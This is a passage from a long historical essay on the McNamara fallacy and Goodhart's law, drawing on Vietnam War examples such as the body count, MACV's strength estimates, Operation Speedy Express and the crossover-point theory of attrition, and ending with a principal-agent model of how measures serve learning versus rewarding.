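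Daniel Yankelovich measured public attitudes for a living, so he wasn't against measurement. In a 2000 interview, he recalled that Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan and others had complained that America lacked social indicators as good as its economic ones. He also had a commercial reason to tell marketers that their figures missed something, because firms like his could supply what was missing.

Many people date the term to 1972, as does the web post *The McNamara Fallacy* (2018). John and colleagues cite a text from that year. Academic authors often cite *Corporate Priorities*, a report that Yankelovich's firm issued in 1972, as the source. The speech and the article both date from before 1972.

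The phrase doesn't seem to have caught on at once. In *Role Conflict*, Nason and Armstrong (1972) cite a November 1971 newspaper report of a speech Yankelovich gave to the same club, probably the same speech. They took only a survey result from it, that public confidence in business to balance profit with service had fallen from an average of 56% to 29% in 1970. In *‘McNamara's’ and Other Fallacies in Dentistry*, the dentist Kelleher (2021) credits the management writer Charles Handy with popularising the phrase in *The Empty Raincoat*, which Kelleher dates to 1984 but which came out in 1994.

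### Ford or Vietnam

Yankelovich's own example was Ford, though popular accounts disagree about whether he was thinking of McNamara's years there or of the war. According to Jono's summary of the article, Yankelovich had given Ford research on small cars that included both statistics and findings about what such cars meant to people. As Ford assessed the research, it dropped the findings about meaning and kept the less significant statistics on buyers.

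In the speech he also said that people had justly praised McNamara's method "in business and in government", so he had the Pentagon in mind as well. But American troops were still fighting in Vietnam in October 1971, so he can hardly have blamed the fallacy for America's defeat there, as some accounts claim. He called McNamara "a brilliant and dedicated man" and said he meant no disrespect. He saw the fallacy as a general habit among managers, one he had encountered at Ford, and later writers made Vietnam the standard example.

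The Ford story depends on the word of a contractor whose client had ignored some of his work, and Jono's summary doesn't say who at Ford discarded the findings. A designer's memories suggest the company was more open to small cars than the story implies. In Indie Auto's *Gordon Buehrig on Ford’s attitude about small cars circa 1960* (2023), Buehrig recalls pressing for a small car while McNamara headed the Ford Division. The company bought a Volkswagen and took it apart, and the head of product planning asked Buehrig for sketches of future cars. McNamara backed the Falcon, a compact launched for 1960. If discarding the research had any effect, it was on the kind of small car Ford built.

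### Lansdale's missing factor

Edward Lansdale was an American air force general and a specialist in fighting guerrillas. According to the story, McNamara was compiling a list of figures early in 1962 to track the Vietnam War, and Lansdale told him the list lacked an "x-factor". McNamara pencilled it in and asked what it was. When Lansdale explained that he meant the feelings of ordinary people in the Vietnamese countryside, McNamara erased it and said sarcastically that Lansdale couldn't measure it.

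Most writers who cite a source for this exchange cite Rufus Phillips's memoir *Why Vietnam Matters* (2008), published 46 years after the event. Phillips knew both Lansdale and McNamara to some degree. He arrived in South Vietnam in 1954 as a junior officer on loan to the CIA and, according to HistoryNet, became Lansdale's protégé. In September 1963 he and McNamara both attended a White House meeting on Vietnam. But he probably learned of the x-factor from Lansdale, who died in 1987.

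Lansdale had reason to remember McNamara unkindly. An extract from Phillips's book in Asia Society's *'Tangibles' vs. 'Intangibles' in Vietnam* describes an earlier briefing. Lansdale told McNamara that the enemy, who wore sandals and tattered black pajamas, were winning because winning "takes ideas and ideals". McNamara let him talk for about ten minutes, asked if that was all, and rarely called on him again. In October 1961 Lansdale joined a presidential mission to Vietnam, but then found that he would not be in the formal high-level meetings.

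The anecdote also sums up the book's argument. Phillips wrote the book to show that Americans had failed to understand the Vietnamese "on a human level", a phrase of his quoted in Pritzker Military Museum & Library's *Why Vietnam Matters*. Some such exchange probably took place, because a clash over intangibles fits Phillips's other reports of the two men. The pencil, the eraser and the sarcasm are much less certain, because they come from one side of the quarrel and McNamara's version is missing.

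### FitzGerald's doubts and the colonel at Danang

The journalist David Halberstam, who had reported from Vietnam for the *New York Times*, told the second story in his 1972 book *The Best and the Brightest*. He writes that Desmond FitzGerald, the third-ranking man in the CIA, briefed McNamara on Vietnam every week in 1964. One day, after McNamara had pressed him for more and more numbers, FitzGerald said he thought most of the statistics were meaningless and that the war didn't smell right. McNamara nodded curtly and never asked him for another briefing.

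Halberstam did not name the hundreds of people he interviewed for the book, so nobody can tell who gave him this account. FitzGerald died in 1967, before Halberstam began writing, and the story may have passed through a colleague or friend. The date is also doubtful. FitzGerald had left the CIA's Far East Division by early 1963 to run operations against Cuba, and he did not become head of the clandestine service, the job that would make him third in rank, until 1965. Halberstam may have attached a later title to an earlier briefing. FitzGerald could still have said this, but McNamara may have stopped sending for him only because FitzGerald had changed jobs.

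Halberstam tells a better-attested story on the same theme, since he names a witness. When McNamara visited Danang in 1965, a Marine colonel briefed him on the local situation. McNamara interrupted to restate it all in figures. The colonel understood at once and finished his briefing in numbers and percentages, so blatantly that Jack Raymond, a *New York Times* correspondent, started laughing and had to leave the tent. Later that day McNamara told Raymond that the colonel was one of the finest officers he had ever met.

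Unlike Lansdale and FitzGerald, who supposedly lost McNamara's attention by doubting his numbers, the colonel won his praise by supplying them. Other officers who heard about such praise would have had a reason to supply numbers too. The story therefore shows how a superior's taste for figures can influence what subordinates report, although nothing in it suggests that the colonel's figures were false.

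### The Pentagon computer

In the last of these stories, Pentagon officials feed a computer all the data on the United States and North Vietnam, including population, gross national product, manufacturing capacity and the size of the armed forces. They ask when the United States will win, and the computer takes only a moment to answer that the United States won in 1964.

Harry Summers, an American army colonel and strategist, made the story famous, but he told it as a soldiers' joke, not as something he had seen. In *Vietnam Lessons*, he writes that it "made the rounds of the Army" in the closing days of the war, and he adds "so the story goes". He doesn't name anyone or identify the machine. He uses the story to introduce professional soldiers' complaint that they had won every major battle and still lost the war.

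The joke isn't about McNamara either. Summers sets it in 1969, when the Nixon administration took over, and McNamara had left the Pentagon in February 1968. Writers connect it with him because of the methods he brought to the department. The Friday Times' *Lessons Of Vietnam* (2022), for example, goes straight from the joke to systems analysis, which it credits to Jay Forrester of MIT. Systems analysis came from RAND, and Forrester founded a different field, system dynamics.

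### Leaving things out and spoiling what is counted

The joke still illustrates the fallacy well. Every figure entered into the computer could be accurate, and nobody has inflated any of them to please a superior. The answer is wrong because the officials left out how long each side was willing to fight. Goodhart's law describes a different failure, in which a number stops being informative because people act on it.

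Ford's small-car research is an example of the McNamara fallacy but not of Goodhart's law. If Yankelovich's account is right, dropping the other findings did not make the statistics Ford kept any less accurate, and the buyers who answered the survey had nothing to gain from the result. Ford just knew less than it could have. A case like this fails the third of the four checks because nobody was trying to raise a number.

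Goodhart's law can apply without the McNamara fallacy. A restaurant owner might pay staff a bonus for high online ratings, one of the incentives Jono mentions, while also reading customers' letters, eating in the dining room and knowing that ratings are a poor guide to the cooking. Although she has overlooked nothing important, the bonus leads staff to write fake reviews, and the rating loses its value.

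Calling all the problems with the Vietnam body count "the McNamara fallacy" conflates a mistake about what matters with an incentive to exaggerate. The mistake was that American leaders, according to McNamara's critics, neglected morale, political support and the will to keep fighting because these were harder to count than corpses. The incentive arose because commanders judged units by the number of enemy dead they reported, and many officers believed that the reports were inflated.

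The two failures need different remedies, and the remedy for one can cause the other. Suppose McNamara had kept Lansdale's x-factor on his list, and his staff had asked 100 villagers in each district whether they supported the government. In one district, 40 say yes. The figure is crude, but he learns something from it. He then announces that he will promote district officials whose figure rises. The next year, soldiers stand beside the interviewers, and 70 villagers say yes. McNamara is no longer ignoring how people feel, but he can't trust the new figure.

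The two ideas also overlap. People can distort their actions to suit a measure only if the measure leaves something out, as the pothole count left out the depth of the holes. Goodhart's law requires this gap, but it doesn't require anyone to overlook it, as the McNamara fallacy does. The restaurant owner knew what her ratings missed, and the staff still exploited the gap.

Leaving something out of a measure can also do much more harm when someone optimises for that measure. In Neth's invented society, a planner who looks only at happiness gets a poor picture of how people are doing, and if the planner then maximises happiness, that also destroys all the beauty.

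### McNamara's doubts

The anecdotes portray McNamara as unable to take in anything without a number attached. The real McNamara gave his critics good material when he said, on his first visit to Vietnam, in 1962, that every quantitative measurement showed America was winning.

By 1966 McNamara was asking about the enemy's will to continue, which he supposedly thought unimportant. He requested a CIA study of it, and the analysts reported in August that the American effort then planned was unlikely to break that will. That summer a group of scientists, also at his request, studied the bombing of North Vietnam and found no measurable effect on Hanoi's ability to support the war in the South.

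On 14 October 1966 McNamara wrote to President Johnson that he saw no reasonable way to end the war soon. Even allowing for exaggerated reports, he thought the enemy was losing more than 60,000 men a year. But he saw no sign that their morale would break, and he believed they could more than replace the losses. He also wrote that the campaign to win over the countryside had, if anything, gone backward. He considered morale and politics, which are hard to count, alongside the casualty figures, and concluded that the figures were not the good sign optimists hoped for.

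In May 1967 McNamara advised Johnson against a large increase in troops and in favour of limiting the bombing, partly because it was killing and injuring so many civilians. In June he ordered a history of American decisions on Vietnam, which filled 47 volumes and became known as the Pentagon Papers when newspapers began to print it in 1971. *‘I Made Mistakes’* (2019), a history of his Vietnam policy, describes him bypassing the State Department in 1967 to run a peace overture himself. He was returning to ideas he had defended under President Kennedy. In October 1963, for instance, he had recommended a plan to withdraw most American military personnel by the end of 1965.

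McNamara kept most of this from the public, and the war went on. In his memoir *In Retrospect* (1995) he wrote that he and his colleagues had been "terribly wrong". He blamed, among other things, their ignorance of Vietnamese history and politics and their underestimation of nationalism. He conceded that many of the wartime measures had been misleading. But he still defended counting whatever could be counted, including the dead in a war of attrition, and said he had always known that some things could not be quantified.

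### How far numbers drove his decisions

Halberstam thought McNamara's faith in figures had blinded him and called him "a fool". The New Republic's *How We Lost* makes a less personal version of this criticism, using the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz's distinction between preparing for war and fighting it. Preparation deals with fixed quantities such as supplies, which officials can program and compute, while fighting depends on will, uncertainty and an opponent who reacts. On this view, McNamara's methods were sound for equipping an army but unsuitable for directing one in battle.

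Others find causes that have little to do with statistics. The CIA's *Thoughts Engendered Robert McNamaras*, an essay prompted by his memoir, notes that the predicament in Vietnam predated the Kennedy administration. It also discusses why the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, held opposite views in the 1950s and the 1960s. General Matthew Ridgway and other army leaders had the most influence in 1954, but enthusiasts for air power were gaining influence a decade later. By then the United States was also stuck in the war itself, rather than watching the French fight it.

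*‘I Made Mistakes’* explains McNamara's conduct by how he understood his job. In this account, he worked under restrictions he had imposed on himself and began to question the administration's strategy only once he had nothing left to lose. If this is right, trust in numbers cannot explain his conduct in the later years, because he had stopped believing that they showed progress well before he stopped carrying out the policy.

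A critic can accept that and still fault McNamara for what he failed to learn earlier. The New York Review of Books cites a *New Yorker* article by Joseph Alsop, a fierce anti-Communist who had visited a Communist-controlled area in late 1954. Alsop concluded that the Viet Minh could not have resisted the French for even one year "without the people’s strong, united support". McNamara didn't need a new indicator to learn this. But many other officials with no special love of statistics could have read the same article, and they also went to war.

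Listening to Lansdale might not have changed the outcome. In *Lost Opportunities in Vietnam* (Lawrence, Daddis and colleagues, 2018), a discussion of a Lansdale biography, Lawrence reports that most academic historians think better American decisions could not have won the war, because the South Vietnamese state was so flawed and the Communists had so much Soviet and Chinese support. With a better list of indicators, McNamara might have learned this sooner, but South Vietnam would not have had a stronger government.

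## The Vietnam body count and the strategy of attrition

By late 1966 McNamara no longer believed that enemy deaths were bringing the war closer to an end, but American officers in Vietnam kept counting them. Commanders used the body count to judge units, and MACV, the American headquarters in Saigon, used it to estimate whether the enemy was losing men faster than they could be replaced. The count could be useful for either purpose and not the other.

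### How officers made the count

Washington never let the army launch a large ground invasion of North Vietnam or Laos. Moïse explains in *The War in Numbers*, a chapter on the war's statistics, that commanders therefore placed much of their hope in attrition, which meant killing so many enemy soldiers inside South Vietnam that the communists would see they could not win. The enemy forces were the Viet Cong, communist-led insurgents from the South, and units of the North Vietnamese army. McNamara recalled in *In Retrospect* that General William Westmoreland, who took over MACV in June 1964, pursued attrition with growing intensity from 1965 to 1967.

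After a fight, soldiers searched the ground for bodies if they could, and their officer radioed a body count to the next headquarters up. Each headquarters added up the reports from below and sent the total higher, until the count reached Saigon.

The Systems Analysis office in McNamara's Pentagon published a monthly report on the war, and Thayer (1975) reprinted every article from it in *A Systems Analysis View of the Vietnam War 1965-1972*. A November 1967 article credits American forces with vigorous efforts to keep the count honest, then lists what made that hard. The enemy gave priority to recovering their dead. Jungle and swamp hid bodies, and snipers could make a search too dangerous. Artillery and bombers killed people where nobody could go and look. When a count made a battle look bad, officers felt strong pressure to estimate and perhaps exaggerate.

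Some units added "probables", people they thought they had killed but whose bodies they had not found. *Myth body counts were falsified*, a page on a veterans' website, describes its writer finding wooden hooks that North Vietnamese soldiers used to drag away their dead. He thinks some commanders may have reported confirmed and probable deaths as one figure, but doubts that this was general practice.

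MACV also added an estimate of the wounded men who later died or never fought again. At first it assumed 28 for every 100 dead, and by 1967 it assumed 35, so a count of 1,000 became a loss of 1,350. The Systems Analysis office later used captured medical records to estimate about 15 for every 100. Platoon leaders had no influence over this ratio, so if it was too high, the error would have existed even without pressure on the count.

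### Short tours and promotions

*A Vicious Entanglement, Part V* (Askonas, 2017), an essay based mainly on the historian Gregory Daddis's book *No Sure Victory*, explains why the body count mattered so much to officers in the field. They generally held a command for six or twelve months, during which their superiors evaluated them. Rebuilding villages and winning support for the government took much longer, so the body count was the one measure an officer could reliably raise before he went home.

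Superiors made their expectations clear. Douglas Kinnard, a brigadier general, overheard a colonel tell a senior general that the Viet Cong were getting harder to find. The general replied, "Well, brigade commanders aren't." *Douglas Kinnard, Army brigadier general and professor, dies at 91* (2013) repeats the exchange from a book of interviews.

Moïse writes that an officer who did not report high counts damaged his chances of promotion. Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded a battalion in Vietnam and later led American forces against Iraq, described how callers on the radio asked for his count after a battle. When he said he didn't know, the caller told him to make one up. Schwarzkopf recalled that an officer would eventually say 250 "just to get them off your back".

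Not every commander cooperated. According to HistoryNet, General Frederick Weyand, who led the 25th Infantry Division, told an interviewer that he did not know his division's body count and hardly cared. He later rose to the top of the army, but his success is weak evidence about the risk a lieutenant colonel ran by ignoring the count.

### What the generals told Kinnard

War Room, the Army War College's online journal, reports that after the war Kinnard sent a 60-item questionnaire to 173 army generals who had held commands in Vietnam between 1965 and 1972. About 67% replied, and he interviewed twenty of them, according to the publisher's description on World of Books. Of those who answered, 61% said the body count was "often inflated", or about 70 men if nearly all who replied answered that question.

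Kinnard himself later told the *Washington Post* that 61% had called the count "grossly exaggerated", and many writers have repeated the stronger phrase. The survey's word was "often", which supports the claim that false reports were common. It does not show how far those reports were from the truth, as "grossly" implies.

The written comments reveal more than the percentage. History News Network quotes one general who wrote that many commanders "resorted to false reports to prevent their own relief" (dismissal from command). Another said he had never trusted the reports of one of his division commanders. A third shuddered to think how many American soldiers had died on missions to count bodies.

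These men were looking back on a lost war, and some may have been glad to blame their colleagues, but they were also criticising a system they had run. Junior officers had made the same complaint during the war. In a 1970 army study of professional standards, some described quotas for enemy dead and orders to go out and recount until they met them.

### Notebooks and mess registers

The Systems Analysis office needed figures on enemy deaths that American officers could not have inflated. Troops had captured account books, mess registers, medical reports and private notebooks, some of which recorded how many men an enemy unit had and how many had died. An analyst could calculate a monthly death rate from each of these, average the rates and apply the result to the whole enemy force.

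The enemy's records also had weaknesses. One notebook from December 1965 credits a few small Viet Cong units with about 350 men with putting 484 American and Korean soldiers out of action and shooting down 16 aircraft. But a unit's record of its own dead had a practical use, because someone had to know how many men to feed and how many to replace.

MACV tried the method first, with 70 documents. It arrived at a death rate of 2.13% a month and a total of about 58,000 killed in 1966, slightly above the official count of 55,524. The Systems Analysis office then found that MACV had mistakenly treated every document as covering one month, although the average was longer. One report listed 67 deaths in a force of 596, which MACV would have entered as a monthly rate of 11.2%. The deaths had taken place over six months, so the monthly rate was 1.9%.

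With the right periods, the average rate fell to 1.48%. The office also replaced MACV's strength figures with later, fuller ones. That change alone raised the estimate for 1966 to 63,600, but both changes together brought it to about 44,000, a fifth below the official count. The same 70 documents could therefore show that officers had reported too few deaths or too many, depending on the periods used.

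In January 1968 the office published a larger study, based on 84 documents. It estimated that 127,400 enemy soldiers died in action from 1965 to 1967, 29% fewer than the official 179,100. It suggested that the gap came from double counting, faulty counts and the deaths of civilians whom the Viet Cong forced to carry ammunition and supplies.

By October the office had 136 documents, and the gap had widened. It now estimated 138,100 killed from 1965 to June 1968, about half the official count of roughly 273,000. The estimate fell partly because the office had corrected its method. Its January study had excluded documents in which a unit reported no deaths, which made the average death rate too high.

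The October figure is less certain than it looks. Fighting was exceptionally heavy in the first half of 1968, and the office had only 17 documents from combat units for those months. It calculated the death rate in three ways, which gave 1.5%, 5.4% and 8.2% a month. The office chose the middle figure and admitted that it was not very confident in that choice.

All these estimates also depend on MACV's figures for enemy strength, which the analysts multiplied by their death rates. Moïse shows that those figures were usually too low. For January 1968, for example, MACV first reported 55,744 men in North Vietnamese units in the South, but by July its officers admitted there had been 93,501. If the whole enemy force between 1965 and 1967 was 41% larger than the analysts assumed, and died at the same rate, their estimate of 127,400 deaths rises to the official 179,100. Nobody knows whether the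 error was that large, and part-time guerrillas probably died at a lower rate than regular soldiers. But the captured documents can show that the count was a third too high only if the strength figures were about right.

### An error of 15 or 20 percent

Askonas writes that American estimates of enemy deaths do not seem to have been off by more than 15 or 20 percent, given what historians now know about North Vietnamese casualties. He also argues that artillery and bombing accounted for the largest share of the deaths in the count, and that their assessments were stricter than those for small infantry patrols.

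The second argument is hard to reconcile with the Systems Analysis office's list, which includes artillery and air strikes among the reasons for inaccurate counts. Nobody could check even a cautious estimate of deaths made from the air.

Moïse reaches a similar conclusion about the total with a better argument. He accepts that exaggeration was common and often wild, but he thinks fewer than half of the communist soldiers who died did so where Americans or South Vietnamese could count them. The uncounted deaths roughly offset the ones officers invented, and may have outnumbered them.

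If 100 enemy soldiers die in a month, Americans find 50 of the bodies, and officers report 100, MACV has the right total even though officers invented half of the bodies they reported. It would still be wrong about what each battalion had done, because the officers who invented bodies were not necessarily the ones whose shells had killed people out of sight. Kinnard's generals and Askonas can therefore both be right, since the generals were judging whether the reports were honest and Askonas was judging the size of the total.

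The postwar figures are not enough to establish how accurate that sum was. The United States claimed that 851,000 communist soldiers died by hostile action from 1965 to 1972. Hanoi has given figures of 1.1 million dead and 300,000 missing for the whole war, which Moïse takes for rough estimates because they are so round. They cover more years than the American figure and do not separate combat deaths from deaths by disease. Vietnam's defence ministry has also given a figure of 849,018 military dead from 1955 to 1975, about a third of them outside combat. That leaves about 566,000 combat deaths, far below the American claim, but adding the 300,000 missing brings the total to 866,000, slightly above it. The evidence is consistent with an error of 15% or 30%.

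Some of the dead may also have been civilians. Robert Gard, a retired general, said that when the body count is the measure of success, people tend to "count every body as an enemy soldier". According to a summary on Surf Wiki, the historian Guenter Lewy suggested that the American count may have included 222,000 civilians, which is about a quarter of the 851,000. If Lewy was right, the total could be nearly accurate only because a similar number of soldiers died uncounted. Even then, a very large number of civilian deaths would be recorded as enemy deaths.

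*Pentagon Papers Part IV C 6 b* offers another defence of the count. It says that reports had overstated enemy losses but calls the bias "reasonably consistent". This is Nove's law of equal cheating applied to a war, and it holds up fairly well over these three years. The official number of dead was 2.5 times as high in 1967 as in 1965, and in the January 1968 study it was 2.2 times as high. The official figures could therefore show whether the killing was increasing, but the strategy of attrition needed more than a trend, because it depended on whether losses exceeded replacements.

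### Operation Speedy Express

Operation Speedy Express, which the 9th Infantry Division carried out in the Mekong Delta from December 1968 to May 1969, is the best-known case of a unit pursuing the body count at the expense of the war's other aims. The division's commander, Major General Julian Ewell, was enthusiastic about the body count. According to Askonas, the division reported 10,899 enemy dead and 2,579 captured but found only 748 weapons, a ratio of almost 15 dead to each weapon.

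Captured weapons are a useful check because an officer who claims a rifle can be asked to produce it. But the ratio alone doesn't prove that most of the dead were unarmed. Soldiers who dragged away bodies would also have taken rifles, which were easier to carry and more useful. The notebook with the boast about 16 aircraft records the loss of only two rifles and a carbine in fighting that, by the American analysts' reading, killed 22 of the writer's comrades. That is about seven dead per weapon. Speedy Express had twice that ratio over six months, which is suspicious, but the evidence that the dead included thousands of civilians comes from other sources.

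In 1969 American advisers reported that Ewell's division had driven up its count by killing civilians. General Creighton Abrams, Westmoreland's successor at MACV, learned of these reports that year, according to The Nation's *The Pentagon Book Club*. In 1971 two *Newsweek* reporters investigated the operation, and an American official told them that as many as 5,000 noncombatants had died. Abrams claimed to one of the reporters, Kevin Buckley, that he had no information, and refused an interview. An army inspector general later estimated 5,000 to 7,000 civilian casualties. If all of these people died and the division counted every one as an enemy soldier, they made up 46% to 64% of its total. None of these figures comes from a body-by-body investigation.

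Speedy Express combines false reporting with distorted action. Reporting a dead farmer as a guerrilla is false, and if soldiers killed him to raise the count, the measure also changed what they did. Officials working on pacification, the effort to bring the countryside under the government's control, were furious. Askonas says the operation undid years of their work. By promoting Ewell to a higher command, Abrams showed other officers what kind of result he would reward.

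It remains uncertain how far the body count caused the civilian deaths, because an army that uses helicopters and artillery in a crowded delta will kill civilians even if nobody is counting. The main evidence that the division killed more of them to raise the count is the accusation by the advisers, who were there at the time. Their accusation does not show how many civilians would have lived if Ewell had cared less about the count.

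A smaller case from the same war is easier to interpret. In 1964 American advisers to the South Vietnamese navy began to judge coastal patrols by how many fishing boats they searched each month. A Vietnamese officer who commanded the patrols recalled that crews then went where fishing boats were most numerous instead of where they were more likely to find insurgents. Moïse, who reports this, does not suggest that anyone falsified a search.

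### The crossover point

Headquarters had a theory that connected the count with victory. In any year, the enemy gained *I* soldiers who came down from the North (infiltration) and *R* recruits from the South. If *K* soldiers died in action, a further share *w* of that number died or became disabled from wounds, *C* became prisoners and *D* defected, his losses were

*L* = *K*(1 + *w*) + *C* + *D*

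The crossover point is where *L* first exceeds *I* + *R*. Beyond it, the enemy force shrinks, and if the losses continue, it should eventually become too weak to fight.

According to the January 1968 study, official enemy losses in 1966 were 90,700 and MACV estimated 172,500 replacements, so the enemy was far from the crossover point. For 1967 the official figures were 88,100 killed, 6,000 prisoners and 17,700 defectors. Adding 35 men lost to wounds for every 100 killed brings total losses to about 142,600. MACV estimated 80,000 infiltrators and 42,000 recruits, or 122,000 replacements. On these figures, losses exceeded replacements by about 20,600 men, and the enemy had passed the crossover point.

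Correcting the number killed also lowers the number lost to wounds, because MACV calculated the number lost to wounds from the number killed. The first four rows of the table use MACV's formula, and the last two use the Systems Analysis office's own estimates.

| Estimate for 1967 | Killed | All losses | Losses minus replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official count | 88,100 | 142,600 | +20,600 |
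| Count reduced by 15% | 74,900 | 124,800 | +2,800 |
| Count reduced by 20% | 70,500 | 118,800 | −3,200 |
| Count reduced by 30% | 61,700 | 107,000 | −15,000 |
| Systems Analysis, January 1968 | 58,000 | 145,400 | +23,400 |
| Systems Analysis, October 1968 | 37,500 | 58,900 | −63,100 |

Reducing the 1967 body count by about 17%, which is within Askonas's range, changes the result from a shrinking enemy force to a growing one. An error that he thinks leaves the count useful was therefore large enough to make a growing enemy force appear to be shrinking. Defense Department officials reportedly thought the count for the whole war should be reduced by 30%, and with that reduction the enemy was gaining men in 1967.

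The last two rows show that other parts of the total could matter even more. In January the office cut the number killed by a third but still estimated higher total losses than MACV did, because it added 33,400 men lost to disease, which MACV did not estimate, and 40,800 deserters and defectors, more than twice the official number. In October it dropped the disease losses because it could not document them, and it lowered its estimate of deserters to 8,300 based on better evidence about guerrillas. Its estimate of total losses for the same year fell by more than half in nine months.

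The estimates of enemy replacements were no more reliable. MACV's infiltration figures for late 1967 were incomplete, so it doubled the 40,000 reported for the first half of the year. It also assumed that recruitment in the South had dropped from 84,000 in 1966 to 42,000 in 1967. If recruitment had stayed at 84,000, replacements would have totaled 164,000, and the official losses would have fallen 21,400 short of the crossover point even without correcting the body count.

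### An enemy who could refuse to fight

Under the formula, American commanders could raise enemy losses by fighting harder. The first issue of the Systems Analysis report contained evidence against this. Between the last quarter of 1965 and the last quarter of 1966, allied operations increased greatly, and armed helicopter flights doubled to more than 28,000 a month. The analysts concluded that these increases had apparently made little difference to the enemy's loss rate.

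Moïse's monthly figures for American combat deaths support the same conclusion. In May 1968, during a communist offensive, 2,169 Americans died in combat, compared with 600 in October. The United States had more than half a million troops in the country for most of that year and was bombing at close to its highest rate of the war, so the size of the American effort cannot explain the difference. The fighting rose when the communists attacked and fell when they withdrew to recover, which also reduced their own losses.

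The communists could not fully control their losses. The official number of enemy dead rose by 59% between 1966 and 1967, while American strength in Vietnam grew by about a quarter. Even if officers exaggerated more in the second year, such a large increase suggests that more American troops did kill more people. The communists also lost so many men in the 1968 offensives that they lost ground in the countryside for the next two years. But Hanoi had chosen to launch those attacks, and it could choose to fight on a smaller scale afterwards.

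Hanoi was also willing to lose far more men than American planners expected. Moïse estimates that about twenty communist soldiers died for every American. The communists lost more than twice as many men as the Americans and South Vietnamese combined. Harold Ford, reviewing McNamara's memoir for the CIA, described them as "a foe willing to absorb enormous casualties". Askonas considers this misjudgment the main American error, greater than any mistake in the count.

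McNamara had recognized the problem by October 1966, when he wrote in a memorandum that the enemy had adopted a strategy of "keeping us busy and waiting us out" (reprinted in *Reading the American Past*). In another memorandum, from May 1967, he judged that Hanoi would probably not negotiate before the American election of November 1968, and that sending more American troops was unlikely to change its mind (*Foreign Relations, 1964-1968, Volume V*). A government that plans to outlast its opponent can respond to heavier losses by sending more men or by fighting less, and either choice moves the crossover point.

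### The checks in the field

Askonas calls the count in the field a straightforward victim of Goodhart's law. He argues that the numbers would have remained a valuable measure of progress if MACV could have collected them in complete secrecy. The careers of the people who did the counting depended on the count.

The body count story easily passes the first and third checks. Schwarzkopf admitted to false reports, and generals described the fear of dismissal that produced them. The evidence for the second check is thinner. American units reported bodies from the start of the large-scale ground war in 1965, so there is no earlier period when they counted bodies without being rewarded for it. An honest count of enemy soldiers would probably have shown something about a unit's success in battle. But the count was never a good guide to pacification, because a battalion that kept the Viet Cong away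 from villages without a fight would have scored zero.

On the fourth check, pressure explains the invented numbers, because Schwarzkopf had no other reason to say 250. It does not explain the errors that arose because bodies were hidden in the jungle and guerrillas without uniforms were hard to tell from farmers. Those errors would have remained in Askonas's secret count. The evidence from the field therefore supports Strathern's claim that a target stops being a good measure, and supports it well, as long as the measure is of a unit's performance. Speedy Express adds evidence for Campbell's further claim that the work itself gets worse, though it is uncertain how much of the harm was due to the count.

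### The checks at headquarters

MACV collected more than 180 measures of the war, including the hamlet grades, and Askonas argues that Westmoreland knew the body count's limits. On this reading, headquarters had a fairly accurate count but used it to apply a mistaken theory. If so, the failure of attrition is not a case of Goodhart's law, because even a perfect count would have led to the same defeat.

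The second check supports him. The aim was to make Hanoi give up, and the body count had never shown how close Hanoi was to doing so. Between 1965 and 1966 the official number of enemy killed rose from 35,500 to 55,500, while MACV's own estimate of enemy strength grew by 59,000 men. The relation between the count and progress toward that aim did not hold in the first two years of the ground war, so it could not collapse later under pressure.

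Askonas's reading is too generous in one respect. The 1967 figures are so close to the crossover point that an exaggeration of a fifth could have persuaded a general that he was winning the war of attrition. False reports from the field may have kept a bad theory in use longer. The theory was bad even with accurate counts, because Hanoi could have raised infiltration the following year.

Headquarters also pushed to keep estimates of enemy strength low. In early 1967 MACV's intelligence chief, Joseph McChristian, prepared new estimates that would have raised the figures for guerrillas and militia by more than half. Westmoreland, worried about the press, Congress and the president, blocked the change. McChristian's successor, Phillip Davidson, told his officers in August that the figure for combat strength "must take a steady and significant downward trend". At meetings with the CIA that summer,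 MACV analysts defended totals they believed were too low. In October MACV removed the militias and political workers from the total, which fell from 295,840 to 235,852.

This episode passes the checks better than the body count at headquarters does. Moïse calls the figure of 79,600 regular troops for January 1966 an underestimate, but more reliable than any figure MACV had previously issued for enemy strength. Two years later, after officers had learned what their superiors wanted, the number for North Vietnamese regulars was 40% too low, just as those troops were moving south for the Tet Offensive, the communist attacks across South Vietnam that began at the end of January 1968. Moïse thinks that if MACV had acknowledged the build-up, commanders might have taken warnings of an offensive more seriously.

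## Measuring to learn and measuring to reward

MACV used the body count both to find out how the war was going and to judge its officers. The political scientist Leo Blanken and the economist Jason Lepore modelled this double use in *Performance Measurement in Military Operations* (2014). In their model a principal, such as a general, wants success but cannot observe it, so he chooses an imperfect measure. He depends on an agent, such as an officer in the field, who either shares his aim or only wants the measure to be as high as possible.

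### Ten patrols a month

An invented example shows how a measure can be good for learning and bad for rewarding. A general puts one officer in charge of security in each district, and each officer can send out ten patrols a month. The general sees only a score for each district, not its true security. A night patrol keeps guerrillas away from the villages, which adds 2 points to true security and 1 to the score. A daytime parade impresses the inspectors but stops no guerrillas, so it adds 3 points to the score and nothing to security. Calm districts start with 40 points in both security and the score, and troubled ones start with 20 in both.

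| District | Officer | Night patrols | Parades | Score | True security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | Shares the general's aim | 10 | 0 | 50 | 60 |
| Troubled | Shares the general's aim | 10 | 0 | 30 | 40 |
| Calm | Wants a high score | 0 | 10 | 70 | 40 |
| Troubled | Wants a high score | 0 | 10 | 50 | 20 |

If all the officers share the general's aim, true security is always 10 points above the score, so the general can work it out exactly from the score.

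The general learns from the level of the score, but an officer's incentive depends on how the score changes when he does one thing instead of another, which economists call the marginal effect. Replacing one night patrol with a parade raises the score by 2 points and lowers security by 2. An officer who wants a high score will replace all ten patrols, even though the same score was perfectly informative about his colleagues. Kerr's essay on rewarding one thing while hoping for another concerns only the incentive problem.

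The score can stay informative even if every officer chases it. Security is then always 30 points below the score, and a general who knows this can subtract 30. His difficulty begins when he doesn't know which type of officer he has. A score of 50 may come from a calm district with a security of 60 or from a troubled one with a security of 20. If he thinks there is an 80% chance that the officer shares his aim, and the two kinds of district are equally common, his best estimate is

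0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 20 = 52

For the troubled district, this is 32 points too high.

Blanken and Lepore conclude that a principal who is unsure of the agent's type becomes too optimistic. In this example, the general is too optimistic about officers who chase the score and slightly too pessimistic about the others. If he is right that 80% of his officers share his aim, the errors cancel out over many districts, though he still neglects the places that most need help. If only half share it, districts that score 50 have a true average of 40, and he overrates them by 12 points on average. He reads scores of 30 and 70 correctly, because only one type of officer produces each. Half of all districts score 50, so he overrates the war as a whole by 6 points.

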